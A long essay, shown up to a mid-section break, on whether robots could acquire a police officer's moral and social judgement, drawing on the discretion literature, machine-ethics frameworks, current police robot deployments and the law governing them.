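# Can Robots Acquire Human-Like Social and Moral Judgement? Compassion, Ethics and the Work of Police Officers

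## What does it mean to judge a situation as a good police officer does?

Researchers in machine ethics try to make machines behave morally or reason about morality. Much of their work concerns machines that care for patients, drive cars or fight wars. Police work is an unusually hard case because an officer may decide in a few seconds, on poor information, to take away someone's liberty or life, and the law leaves much of that decision to the officer's judgement. Whether a robot could acquire such judgement depends on what that judgement consists of.

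In an invented case, a man stands outside a shop at night with a screwdriver in his hand. A police officer arrives and twice shouts at him to drop it, but the man does not respond. His sister has already called the emergency line and told the dispatcher that her brother is deaf in one ear and has stopped taking his medication.

The officer has much to notice, including how the man holds the screwdriver, whether he faces the lock or the street, how far away he is, who else is near, and whether the door has marks on it. Moral sensitivity means noticing which features of a situation matter morally before anyone points them out. The sister has pointed out that the man is deaf. Without her call, the officer would have had to wonder unprompted why the man did not flinch at a shout.

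The officer then infers what these facts could mean. Someone who ignores an order may be defying it, but he may not have heard it, or may have been too confused or frightened to act. The screwdriver could be a burglar's tool, a weapon, or something he happened to be holding when he left home. A good officer stays ready to revise these guesses, because the sister could be mistaken, and a deaf man who is off his medication can still stab somebody.

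The officer has to weigh the danger to passers-by and to the police against the man's own safety, liberty and health. The shop's property matters much less. It matters a lot whether waiting would do any harm. The law also requires any force to be necessary and proportionate, meaning unavoidable and no greater than the threat warrants. More shouting is probably useless, but short, plain words from the side of his good ear might work, as might a hand signal or his sister's name. At least at first, the officer should probably step back and keep some distance. Police trainers call this de-escalation, which means using time, distance and talk to reduce the need for force.

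The lawful options vary by country and with what the officer finds, but they would usually include:

- watching and doing nothing more for the moment;
- talking to him, and letting him go or taking him home;
- calling the sister, an ambulance or a mental health worker to the scene;
- stopping him and questioning him about the screwdriver;
- arresting him, if there are grounds to suspect an attempted burglary;
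- taking him to hospital against his will, if he meets the legal test for that;
- using force, within the two limits above.

### Why the law leaves the choice open

Discretion is an official's authority to choose among lawful courses of action, including doing nothing. Kenneth Culp Davis, the American administrative lawyer whose *Discretionary Justice* (1969) laid the ground for much later writing on the subject, defined it slightly more broadly. He wrote that an officer has discretion whenever "the effective limits on his power leave him free to make ...". The word "effective" extends the definition to unlawful choices that nobody is in a position to prevent. The criminologist Harold Pepinsky quotes Davis's definition in order to attack it in *Better Living Through Police Discretion* (1984).

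One reason for leaving officers a choice is that rules conflict. The officer outside the shop has a duty to stop crimes, to protect life (including the man's) and to use as little force as necessary. Rushing him serves the first duty but works against the other two, and it is hard to imagine a statute that ranks them for a man who may or may not have heard. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) grouped police officers with teachers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, who all deal with the public face to face and have wide discretion over what people get. He argued that police officers cannot carry instructions for every encounter. If a department issued such instructions, its officers would probably stay off the street or refuse to intervene where there was danger.

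Legislators also cannot foresee every case. The sociologist Egon Bittner, in *Florence Nightingale in Pursuit of Willie Sutton* (1974), described what he had seen patrol officers do. They helped a tenant who was behind on rent get medication from among the belongings his landlord was holding. They settled a dispute between parents over whether a sick child should have treatment, and one officer adjudicated between a priest and an organist who wanted access to the church. Bittner concluded that one could not say with finality of any human problem, real or imaginable, that it could never become police business.

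Some rules would be cruel if officials always enforced them. Lipsky's example is a New York drug law that set severe mandatory sentences to deter traffickers. Under that law, addicts on methadone who occasionally sold a dose faced life imprisonment. The district attorney, Richard Kuh, began charging them with lesser crimes whose penalties he thought fitted what they had done. The public wants impartiality from its agencies, Lipsky wrote, but it also wants "compassion for special circumstances", which no programmed format supplies.

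Discretion much like Kuh's can serve bad purposes just as easily. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority tried to integrate its housing projects with a rule that staff offer each applicant places only in the three projects with the most vacancies, and move anyone who refused to the bottom of the list. Many staff wanted to keep looking after the elderly poor whites they had always favoured. They stretched the exceptions for emergencies, tipped off the applicants they liked and mislaid the files of others, and the plan failed.

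Davis still thought officials should have some discretion. According to Frank Remington, who reviewed the book when it came out, Davis held that every type of government decision has a best point somewhere between strict rule and total discretion, and that research should find it. Officials should confine whatever discretion remains (set its outer limits), structure it (guide its use within those limits, for instance by publishing policies and reasons) and check it (have someone else review it). He thought this most urgent for the police, who make more discretionary decisions in individual cases than any other class of administrator, with, as far as he knew, "no close second".

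Pepinsky objected that officials may have far less discretion than they suppose. He had studied patrol officers who were sure that filing an offence report was up to them. When the dispatcher had named an offence ("check a burglary" as opposed to "check a break-in") and the complainant confirmed that some offence had taken place, they filed a report 90% of the time. When the dispatcher had named none, they filed in four cases out of more than two hundred. Pepinsky therefore redefined discretion as the variation in decisions that an observer cannot explain. That seems wrong, or at least unhelpful here, because an officer who reliably talks before using force, for good reasons, would have less discretion the more reliable he became. The finding is harder to dismiss. It concerns paperwork and not force, so it transfers only loosely, but it suggests that an officer's response depends heavily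 on whether the dispatcher passes on the sister's words or just sends a car to "a man with a weapon", and a robot would depend on the same message.

### What the discretion is for

Bittner also had a theory of why society gives this freedom to the police in particular. He doubted the popular explanation, that they enforce the criminal law, because so little of their work involves it. The International Association of Chiefs of Police estimated that traditional criminal matters took up no more than ten per cent of police effort, and Bittner roughly estimated from 1971 data that a patrol officer made about one arrest a month. The charge was seldom the real reason for the arrest. At a backyard dice game, for example, officers arrested people because something about the situation needed handling, and then found a law that fitted. The officer outside the shop could very likely find a charge too,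 but that would be little help in deciding whether to use it.

According to Bittner, the police respond to "something-that-ought-not-to-be-happening" that somebody had better deal with at once. Only they have the authority to overcome resistance on the spot. He describes police work as "coping with problems in which force may have to be used", rather than as using force. The skill lies in keeping force available while trying to avoid it.

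Several features of that skill bear on whether a machine could have it. Officers apply the rule "it depends" before they sort cases into types, and they can decide whether something is police business only after arriving and looking. Their knowledge is largely acquaintance with particular people, places and past events, so an officer who has met this man before is much better off than one who has read about men like him. Their solutions are also provisional. The officer is expected to get the man and everyone else safely through the night, not to cure him.

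Bittner based most of this on his own observation, wrote it as a polemic, and admitted that the officers he admired were a minority and that needless force and bullying were common. People also disagree about whether the police should be there at all. *Shrinking the Police Footprint* describes American reformers who want to send medics and counsellors, not armed officers, to mental health crises, and adds that many police leaders agree with parts of the programme. Bittner had already accepted that doctors and social workers available around the clock would reduce the demand for police, but he thought a substantial need would remain, because those professions themselves call the police when someone resists. A man with a screwdriver is a borderline case for deciding whom to send.

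### Reading the man, and deciding what he is owed

The case involves both social and moral judgement, and a machine might have one without the other. Social judgement is the ability to read people, which here means working out what the man can hear, what he believes is happening and whether he is about to move. Moral judgement is the ability to work out what ought to be done in a particular situation, for reasons relevant to it, which here largely means working out what the man is owed.

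Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), an article by the psychologist Bertram Malle, explains how people read one another. They assume that others have beliefs, desires and emotions, and they infer these quickly from behaviour. They also know an enormous number of social norms, which narrow down what anyone is likely to do next. A robot with both this ability and this knowledge would predict people far better than one with neither. But prediction can serve any end, and con artists are very good at it. Good intentions are not enough either, since a well-meaning officer who mistakes deafness for defiance may hurt an innocent man.

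Empathy and compassion differ in a similar way. Empathy is understanding another person's state of mind (cognitive empathy) or sharing their feeling (affective empathy). Compassion is concern for someone's suffering and a motive to relieve it. An officer who realises that the man is terrified has cognitive empathy, and one whose own stomach tightens at the sight has affective empathy. Neither has helped him yet, and the second may be too shaken to help him well. A compassionate officer wants the man's fear to stop and acts on that, perhaps by turning off the siren. Compassion need not mean leniency. If the man is a danger to himself, the compassionate choice could be to take him to hospital even though he objects.

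### What kind of machine would this take?

Calling a robot "ethical" can mean several quite different things. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), sorted them out.

An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders. Outside the shop, a remotely driven police robot of the kind forces already use would be an impact agent simply because it could frighten the man or keep an officer out of reach of the screwdriver. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine that pays out the right amount is an implicit agent, as a robot that cannot drive into a person at speed would be.

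An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethically relevant information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and resolve conflicts between principles reasonably. Moor took his examples from fiction, chiefly Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three built-in laws before they act. In the invented case, such a machine would have to represent both the risk to passers-by and the chance that the man has not heard, and choose a response based on both. A *full ethical agent* can do all this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human, such as the officer.

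Moor thought researchers should aim to build explicit agents and leave the question of full agency for later. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, doubted whether the lower end of the scale deserved the word "ethical". There is no ambiguity, for example, about how much money a cash machine should pay out. She argued that moral competence is needed where the right answer is unclear and depends on understanding a human social situation. Much of what engineers had presented as robot ethics looked to her more like safety engineering. The screwdriver case plainly requires moral competence in her sense, because a robot could satisfy every safety specification and still fail to recognise that the man might be deaf.

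### The parts of moral competence

Moor's scale ranks whole machines, whereas Malle has argued for dividing moral competence into its components. In *Right from Wrong* (2014), an interview in Brown Alumni Magazine, he called it "a grave mistake to think of human moral competence as one thing", and said it would be just as grave a mistake to build a single moral module into a robot. Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz set out five components of moral competence in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015).

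*A system of norms* comes first because everything else relies on it. Which human norms apply depends on the context, and norms change as people learn. They also form a loose hierarchy whose order shifts between settings. "Do what a police officer tells you" is a strong norm on a street at night, but it applies much less to someone who could not hear the instruction. An agent has to understand this limit to really know the norm.

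*A moral vocabulary* supplies words for norms, violations and responses to violations, such as blaming, excusing and forgiving. It matters whether someone reports over the radio that the man "refused" or that he "did not respond".

*Moral cognition and affect* covers detecting that someone has broken a norm and judging how much to blame him. Blame depends on what he caused, what he intended and what he could have done instead. Malle and Scheutz give the example of a woman who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About 75% of people assume she meant to. If they learn that she forgot to take it off before leaving the fitting room, the same act stops looking like theft. The sister's phone call changes how the man's silence looks in the same way. Malle and Scheutz found no compelling evidence that moral judgements require affect, though they thought a robot that voiced moral criticism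 coldly could upset the people around it.

*Moral decision and action* is a separate ability. Young children can often spot a violation long before they can take norms into account in their own plans. An agent shows signs of reasoned choice when it represents the problem, searches for relevant information, weighs it, and settles on a course of action that it can still revise. Outside the shop, that means asking the dispatcher what else the sister said, and changing the plan if the man starts moving towards someone.

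*Moral communication* includes explaining one's own conduct and, where necessary, criticising other people's. The officer has to communicate with the man, explain the decision afterwards to the sister and a supervisor, and perhaps tell a colleague to stop shouting. Malle and Scheutz expected that a robot on a police team would have to earn trust before anyone accepted criticism from it.

An agent can have some of these components without others. For example, a system might judge written cases well but be unfit to act in such situations. A later paper, *Learning How to Behave*, regroups the components as two constituents (norms and vocabulary) and three activities (judgement, action and communication). Sharkey wrote in 2017 that no artificial system had come anywhere near having them all. That was before today's language models. These AI systems learn from large amounts of text, and researchers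 now test them directly on moral questions.

Malle's optimism also rests on an assumption that fits police work badly. In the Robohub article he argues that robots will have specific roles in limited settings, so each needs only a manageable share of human norms: a care robot in an old people's home need not know how to behave in a kindergarten. If Bittner is right, the patrol officer's is the one role without such limits. Malle's argument does not carry over to the job as a whole, though it may hold for a small part of it, such as relaying a calm voice to a man with a screwdriver until someone else arrives.

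### Acting rightly, and acting rightly for a reason

Malle and Scheutz listed what ordinary people expect of one another, and said they were not defining "true" moral competence. For judging machines, it is useful to distinguish more sharply between *moral performance*, which is producing morally acceptable outputs by any process, and *moral competence*, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. Moor draws a related distinction between acting "from" ethics and merely acting "according to" it.

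Two robots outside the shop might both stop five metres from the man and wait. One follows a fixed rule to stay five metres from anybody holding a metal object. The other waits because the man may not have heard and nobody else is in reach. They would look the same on film. If a woman then steps out of the next doorway and the man raises the screwdriver towards her, the first robot stays where it is, but the second no longer has a reason to wait. To find out which kind of robot they have, evaluators need to change the facts that matter and see whether the behaviour changes, then check that it stays the same when they change facts that should not matter, such as the man's race or clothes.

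Moor preferred to ask the machine to justify its decisions, arguing that people disagree too much about ethics for their own decisions to be the standard. This helps only if the justification played a part in the decision, and a system could produce an excellent one that didn't. People can do the same, as Pepinsky's patrol officers did when they confidently gave a wrong account of how they made decisions.

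Whether a police robot can behave rightly is therefore a separate question from whether it can do so for the right reasons. The first question is about performance, and enough trials in enough situations would go a long way towards answering it. The second is about competence. It matters in practice because the police role, as Bittner describes it, is so open-ended that no set of trials covers everything an officer may meet, and a machine that gets the right result for an irrelevant reason is likely to go wrong when the situation changes.

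Whether a machine should hold the role is a separate question. Moor notes that a robot might be perfectly competent to choose someone's next meal, and that the person could still reasonably prefer to choose it. Lipsky wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to give up decisions about people to machines, a claim about what the public would accept rather than what machines could do. But Moor also thought the human relief effort after Hurricane Katrina was so badly run that a robot might have distributed the aid more competently and fairly. A machine may be fine for a narrow job without any grasp of reasons, as the cash machine is. To arrest the man outside the shop, even a machine that understood exactly why he did not answer would need someone to give it the authority, and there might be good grounds for refusing.

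## What do police robots do today, and which decisions stay with people?

No police force appears to have given a robot the authority to arrest anyone. Police robots in late 2026 inspect dangerous places, watch streets, direct traffic and tell people to wear helmets. Officers still decide whom to stop, search, fine or use force against.

Some police robots move around with nobody steering them, which makes them look more independent than they are. In *Regulating Police Robots*, a survey of the American market and law, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari describe autonomy as a spectrum. At one end, an operator drives the robot remotely, perhaps helped by features such as software that stops it hitting a wall. Further along, the robot travels to a place by itself while an operator watches and can override it. At the far end, the operator sets a goal, such as patrolling an area, and leaves the robot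 to carry it out. This spectrum describes how much steering a robot needs, not how much discretion it has, and a robot that patrols all night unaided can have no discretion at all.

Police tasks differ a lot in how much discretion they would demand of an officer:

| Task | Discretion an officer would need | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Directing traffic in time with the lights | Almost none | Robots by themselves, in some Chinese cities |
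| Looking inside a building, a tunnel or rubble | Little, once somebody has decided to search | Robots, usually with an officer steering |
| Reminding a rider to wear a helmet | Some, since an officer might let it go | Robots by themselves, in some Chinese cities |
| Picking out suspicious people or behaviour | A good deal | Robots raise alerts and officers respond |
| Handling an accident or a quarrel | A great deal | Officers |
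| Fining, stopping, searching or arresting | A great deal | Officers |
| Using force | The most | Officers, very occasionally through a robot they control |

### Traffic duty in Hangzhou

The traffic robots in Hangzhou, in eastern China, do more by themselves than most police robots. According to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report from August, the local company SUPCON Information has deployed 15 of the wheeled robots since May. Each uses cameras, radar and an onboard computer to identify riders without helmets, e-bikes carrying passengers, vehicles that stop over marked lines and pedestrians who cross against the signal, then gives a polite warning. It also makes a traffic officer's standard arm signals in time with the lights, answers questions about directions and parking, and can connect people to the local police in an emergency.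 From 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. it moves between set positions at a junction without remote control, although traffic police can monitor and dispatch it from a central platform.

SUPCON says the robots have issued more than 170,000 warnings, which works out at roughly a hundred per robot per day. It also says they have helped cut monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines by more than 40%. The company has an interest in these numbers. Reuters could not verify them, and the Hangzhou traffic police did not respond. Even if the fall is real, some of it may fade as riders get used to the robots.

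Strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can interfere with the cameras and radar, but SUPCON says its robots recognise violations with more than 95% accuracy. If that means up to one warning in twenty is mistaken, the robots could have given about 8,500 people mistaken warnings. A mistaken warning does little harm beyond a moment's irritation, but the same error rate would be a serious problem if each warning were a fine.

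The technology journalist Darius Popa (2026) explains in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* that a Chinese traffic police robot records a violation and forwards the file to the traffic police's early warning centre, where a person decides what happens next. The robot cannot detain anyone, because Chinese policing law gives coercive powers to officers and not to equipment.

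An officer at the same junction could ignore a helmetless rider who was plainly rushing a sick child to hospital, but the robot warns that rider like any other. This consistency has some merit, given what the Boston housing staff did with their exceptions, and little is at stake in a reminder. The official in the warning centre can still waive a penalty, but has only the file, which may well not show why the rider was in a hurry. Bittner's patrol officers decided what to do after arriving and looking, whereas here the robot observes the rider and the official decides whether to waive the penalty.

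SUPCON says nearly 50 of its robots are working in about eight Chinese cities, and it expects almost 200 by the end of the year. Other makers are joining in. On November 1, a humanoid from DEEP Robotics patrolled with traffic police at four places along the Hangzhou Marathon. It followed predetermined routes, broadcast safety warnings and answered questions. A company representative quoted in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots join traffic police at China’s Hangzhou Marathon* said dense crowds and highly repetitive tasks made the race a good first job for robots. In a Changsha pilot described in HuffPost Greece's *Ρομπότ τροχονόμος στη Κίνα*, a humanoid handles patrols and traffic control by itself, and police officers are called in for accidents and quarrels. This division of work is sensible because handling a roadside quarrel takes far more discretion than signalling to traffic.

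### Robots that watch and report

Bantian, a subdistrict of Shenzhen, has a robot police station. *坂田机器人警务站正式投用* (解 and 全, 2026) reported on July 10 that it was in service. Its equipment includes humanoids, wheeled robots, robot dogs, drones, driverless patrol vehicles and smart glasses. Their tasks include recognising abnormal behaviour, finding missing people, receiving alarms at the press of a button and responding to emergencies. The ground robots patrol automatically and the drones fly set routes, but commanders inside the station watch the live pictures, give orders and decide where to send people and machines. NDTV Profit reports that the authorities intend the robots to assist officers, not to replace them.

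Dubai has gone further in using machines to spot suspects and crimes. Gulf News' *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles* describes the DPR2, an upgraded driverless patrol vehicle that Dubai's police showed in November. It compares faces and number plates with lists of wanted people and vehicles, and its software also looks for thefts, street fights and people carrying bladed weapons. When it detects one of these, it alerts the operations room, and officers decide how to respond.

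A robot that only reports may still influence what officers do, even though a person makes the important decision. Suppose a DPR2 had driven past the shop where the man stood with his screwdriver. It might well have sent an alert about a person with a bladed weapon, and the officers would have known nothing else on the way there. The patrol officers Pepinsky studied largely followed the dispatcher's label when they filed reports. If officers treat a machine's label the same way, whoever chose the categories has influenced the encounter before any officer arrives. The category used in Bantian, "abnormal behaviour", is even looser than "bladed weapon".

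American police have mostly used robots to get cameras to the scene, leaving people to interpret the footage. Since 2018 the police of Chula Vista, California, have flown drones from the roof of their headquarters to emergency calls. Operators control the drones and tell officers on the ground what they see. By 2023 the programme had responded to more than 16,000 calls, as Isaacs and colleagues report. In Raleigh, North Carolina, the police chief is considering driverless cars that would follow preset routes downtown and stream video to the department's crime centre, according to *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* (2026). Chinese manufacturers already offer more automation. *Robotic dog plays officer* (Zhao, 2026) describes drones at a police technology fair in September that can take off, patrol and land by themselves.

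### Robots that go in first

Robot dogs and bomb-disposal robots are much more common in police work than humanoids, and officers usually steer them. Bloomberg counted more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada that use Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, according to HuffPost Greece's *Ο Τραμπ αγοράζει σκυλιά ρομπότ για τους μετανάστες*. Sending a robot can keep officers out of the line of fire. In 2024, someone shot a Massachusetts State Police robot dog several times during a standoff, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Goes Full RoboCop With $2 Million Mechanical Mutts*.

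In Łódź, Poland, the police have a remote-controlled robot dog that enters a building ahead of them and sends back live pictures. Officers can also talk to people inside through its loudspeaker. According to enikos.gr's *Πολωνία*, the police say the robot cannot replace officers' experience, judgement and decisions. It could already relay a calm voice to the man with the screwdriver, though a loudspeaker may be no better than a shout for someone deaf in one ear. The municipal police in Athens bought robot dogs this summer and immediately used them for fire patrols on Lycabettus hill. Ta Nea's *Ο νέος «τετράποδος» αστυνομικός της Αθήνας δεν τρώει, δεν κουράζεται* (2026) reports that some also search for missing people.

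US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wants Spot for similar jobs. NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that the remotely operated robots do not replace officers or human judgement, and an official has said that they would not make arrests. Scripps News' *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* found in contracting documents that ICE has since committed $1.3 million for four of them. The package includes an arm that can look on top of closets and bunk beds, which sounds more like searching homes or dormitories than tunnels. Boston Dynamics says any suggestion that the robots will support detentions or deportations is false. ICE is probably right that the robots will not replace human judgement or make arrests, but that doesn't settle whether they are harmless, because they can make a raid safer for officers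 and therefore easier to order.

Singapore plans to use humanoids in the same supporting role. On September 30 it opened a centre to develop them, and a minister set a goal of having the first one work alongside officers on "defined tasks" by 2028. CNA's *Blast investigations, prison cell searches* describes a police model that kneels to examine explosion debris while a person controls it remotely. The agency in charge wants robots to take on routine, heavy or dangerous work so that officers can concentrate on work requiring "judgement, empathy and discretion". The government has committed about $100 million to the centre, according to The Straits Times' *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*, partly to develop robots that can reason through multi-step missions and adapt when circumstances change. Such a robot would need to make some choices at the scene, so keeping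 its work separate from the officers' may be harder than it looks in 2026.

### Dallas and San Francisco

In July 2016 a sniper in Dallas killed five police officers and then held out against the rest. When negotiations broke down, the police attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, sent it towards him and detonated the explosives. Har and Lauer (2022), in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*, call this the first time police killed a suspect with a robot. Officers decided to kill the sniper and controlled the robot, which spared them from having to approach him.

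But distance can make police either less or more likely to kill. Police can usually justify killing someone only by the danger to life, and a robot that keeps officers out of range removes part of that danger. It may also give them time to wait, or a way to end the standoff without killing anyone. The same year, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker, Isaacs and colleagues note. But a robot also makes it possible to kill someone when officers might otherwise have had to keep talking.

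San Francisco tried to decide in advance whether police robots could use deadly force. A 2021 California law requires police departments to get their elected governing body's approval for military-style equipment, and in November 2022 the city's police proposed a policy that covered their robots. The department had 17 robots, 12 of which worked. All were remote-controlled, and none had been used to attack anyone. The draft policy, quoted in Robophilosophy's *About Robots in Policing*, allowed deadly force by robot only when the risk to life was imminent and would "outweigh any other force option available to SFPD". The Board of Supervisors approved the policy, then reversed itself about a week later after a public outcry. Police in nearby Oakland had dropped a similar request that October.

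Nobody had proposed letting a machine choose whom to kill, though much of the outcry was about "killer robots". Under the draft, officers would have judged how imminent the threat was and what else might work, as they do before firing a gun. Both cases concern what people may do with a robot, so they are very poor evidence about whether a robot could make such a judgement.

### The law in force

Łódź and Athens both fall under the European Union's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how police handle personal data. Article 11 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. The EU or a member state can allow such decisions by passing a law with suitable safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. A robot that fined riders without an officer's involvement would need such a law,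 but one that only reminded them about helmets probably would not.

The EU's AI Act adds stricter limits on facial recognition. Since February 2025, police may use it live in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or locating suspects in serious crimes. Even then, they may not make a decision against someone based solely on a match. Dubai has a patrol vehicle that can check every passing face against a list of wanted people. Using it that way would be largely illegal in an EU city such as Athens.

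The Act also classes some police systems as high-risk, including certain ones that assess the reliability of evidence or the chance that someone will offend. It requires human oversight of these systems, so people must be able to understand, override and stop them. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026. *The National Law Review* reported in July that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force that month, had postponed it to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The Act's list of high-risk police uses does not mention robots or force, and a robot that only checks for helmets may well fall outside it.

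American law on police robots is less developed. Isaacs and colleagues called the rules "anemic" in 2023 and suggested that courts and legislators might extend existing law on officers' conduct to robots. A 2015 North Dakota law bars police from arming drones with lethal weapons, but it does not cover ground robots or weapons such as tasers. In July 2026, Massachusetts legislators were considering a bill that would prohibit armed robots and the use of robots to threaten or physically restrain people. According to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*, police could still use robots for bomb disposal and in emergencies with an imminent threat, subject to regular reporting and to warrants where the constitution requires them. The Dallas standoff might well have qualified as such an emergency.

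Where there is no statute, the manufacturer's terms of sale may be the main restriction. Boston Dynamics forbids customers to arm its robots, but did not answer when reporters asked what it would do if a customer armed one anyway. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Matthew Guariglia (2026) warned in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* that company ethics currently do more than legislation to keep weapons off American police drones. He pointed to Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, who had just called it "misguided" for a company to ban customers from particular uses. Bry was answering a question about the military, but Skydio also supplies many police forces. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, Guariglia (2026) explains what a ban should contain.

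### A forecast of patrols, chases and force

In February 2026, Ivan Sun, a professor of criminal justice at the University of Delaware, told the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science that robots would be on full patrol in China within three to five years, and that Britain and other Western countries would soon follow. He expected their work to include high-speed chases and the use of force. He said a robot could pursue a robber for five miles without tiring and detect a weapon from 100 metres. Elliott's *'Robocops' could patrol Britain's streets within three years, police experts say* reports two kinds of support for his forecast: the Chinese trials and a survey Sun is planning with Northumbria University. The survey would show 500 to 1,000 British officers animations of a "service" robot and a "crime-fighting" robot, and ask how acceptable they found each.

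The Chinese evidence supports the first half of the forecast fairly well. Deployments are growing quickly, and some cities want to give the robots more tasks. Shenzhen's traffic police have said that robots might later help with initial alcohol screening, accident scenes and collecting evidence, according to Sing Tao Headline's *深圳AI机械交警当值* (2026). But Elliott also writes that Chinese robots already issue fines, which conflicts with Popa's more detailed account, in which people decide on any penalty. If Popa is right, the trials provide no experience of robots exercising police powers, including the use of force.

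The survey measures what officers would accept, not what a robot can do, so it cannot fill that gap. Acceptance may itself be a problem. In *Humanoids in uniform*, Singh, a US police lieutenant who favours the technology, cites research in which people accept humanoids more readily in service roles than in enforcement. He would start them on minor reports, translation and traffic. He notes that courts have yet to decide whether a robot may lawfully take part in enforcement, or who is liable if it injures someone. Exporting the Chinese model also looks slow. An executive at AiMOGA, a Chinese robotics company, told Reuters that police robots abroad would have to fit local police computer systems, obtain certification and comply with data protection rules.

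The history of security robots in the United States is another reason for caution. Proof News found at least 21 deployments there in the past decade, and Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026) describes a decline as well as a rise. Sun could still be right about patrols, since the hardware is improving fast and police forces are short of people. But a robot's ability to run five miles after a suspect has little bearing on whether it should, and the trials and the survey offer almost no support for robots that decide to use force.

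## Can moral judgement be written down as rules for a robot?

The obvious way to prepare a robot for decisions about force is to program in rules written beforehand. Researchers in machine ethics call this a top-down approach. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from cases, feedback or experience, and some designs mix the two. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) surveyed published designs for 48 machines that take ethics into account in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*. Very little of this work had reached physical robots. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts that had given real robots even limited moral principles, one of them Winfield's own.

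### Scoring duties

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson started with Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, a moral theory that already resembled arithmetic. It holds that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus displeasure for everyone it affects. Users of their program, Jeremy, entered how much each person would enjoy or dislike the result of an action (from +2 to −2) and how likely that was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplied each pair of numbers, added the results and recommended the action with the highest total. It worked, but most ethicists reject the theory, partly because it can permit killing one person to save five.

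Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, therefore turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that people have several duties and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross left people to settle conflicts between duties by intuition. The team wanted a procedure instead, so they built a program, MedEthEx, to find one for a single medical dilemma. In this dilemma, a competent adult has refused a treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

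Three duties matter in this dilemma: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. An ethicist scores how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, from +2 to −2. In one training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The antibiotic would almost certainly cure his infection, which will probably kill him if untreated.

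| Action | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 |

The ethicist accepts the decision, because a competent adult has made it freely and it concerns his own body. Adding up the scores gives the opposite answer, by 3 to −2. Giving autonomy more weight doesn't solve the problem. Acceptance wins here only if autonomy weighs more than four-thirds as much as the other two duties combined. But in another training case, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer. The right answer there is to try again, which requires autonomy to weigh less than the other two combined.

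So MedEthEx used inductive logic programming, which finds logical rules to fit a set of examples, to look for thresholds. From four training cases it produced a principle that also covered the other 14 possible cases. The principle was that a doctor should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or seriously fail to improve the patient's life. This is sensible, and a doctor could check it, argue with it or apply it.

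The difficulty is that a person, not the program, has to assign the scores. Suppose the ethicist suspects that the religious patient's family has put pressure on him. The autonomy score for accepting his decision drops from +2 to +1, and the principle now requires the health worker to try again. This one-point change reverses the answer in a case where the patient may die. To assign the score, the ethicist has to judge whether the decision is really the patient's own, which is most of the moral problem.

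The Andersons were open about this dependence, which is partly why they began with a program that advised people. They later put a similar principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, they explain that an overseer, typically a doctor, first tells Nao how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. Nao then chooses between a few options, such as reminding the patient again or emailing the overseer. Where ethicists disagree about a type of situation, the Andersons would not let a machine act by itself. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that not acting is also a moral choice. This matters more on the street than in a care home, because a police robot that stands still while a man raises a screwdriver also affects what happens.

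### Filtering attacks

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, chose a field in which lawyers had already written the rules. He thought robots might eventually fight more humanely than soldiers do, and designed an "ethical governor" to keep an armed robot within the laws of war. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe how it checks each proposal:

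1. It turns sensor readings and mission information into logical statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement for the mission. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack and reports the reason.
3. It checks the obligations. Unless at least one of them requires the attack, it blocks it.
4. It searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If no combination is proportionate, the robot does not fire.

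In one simulated mission, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. Its default was to fire. The governor blocked the attack because a rule prohibited striking identified targets near a cultural landmark, and the cemetery counted as one.

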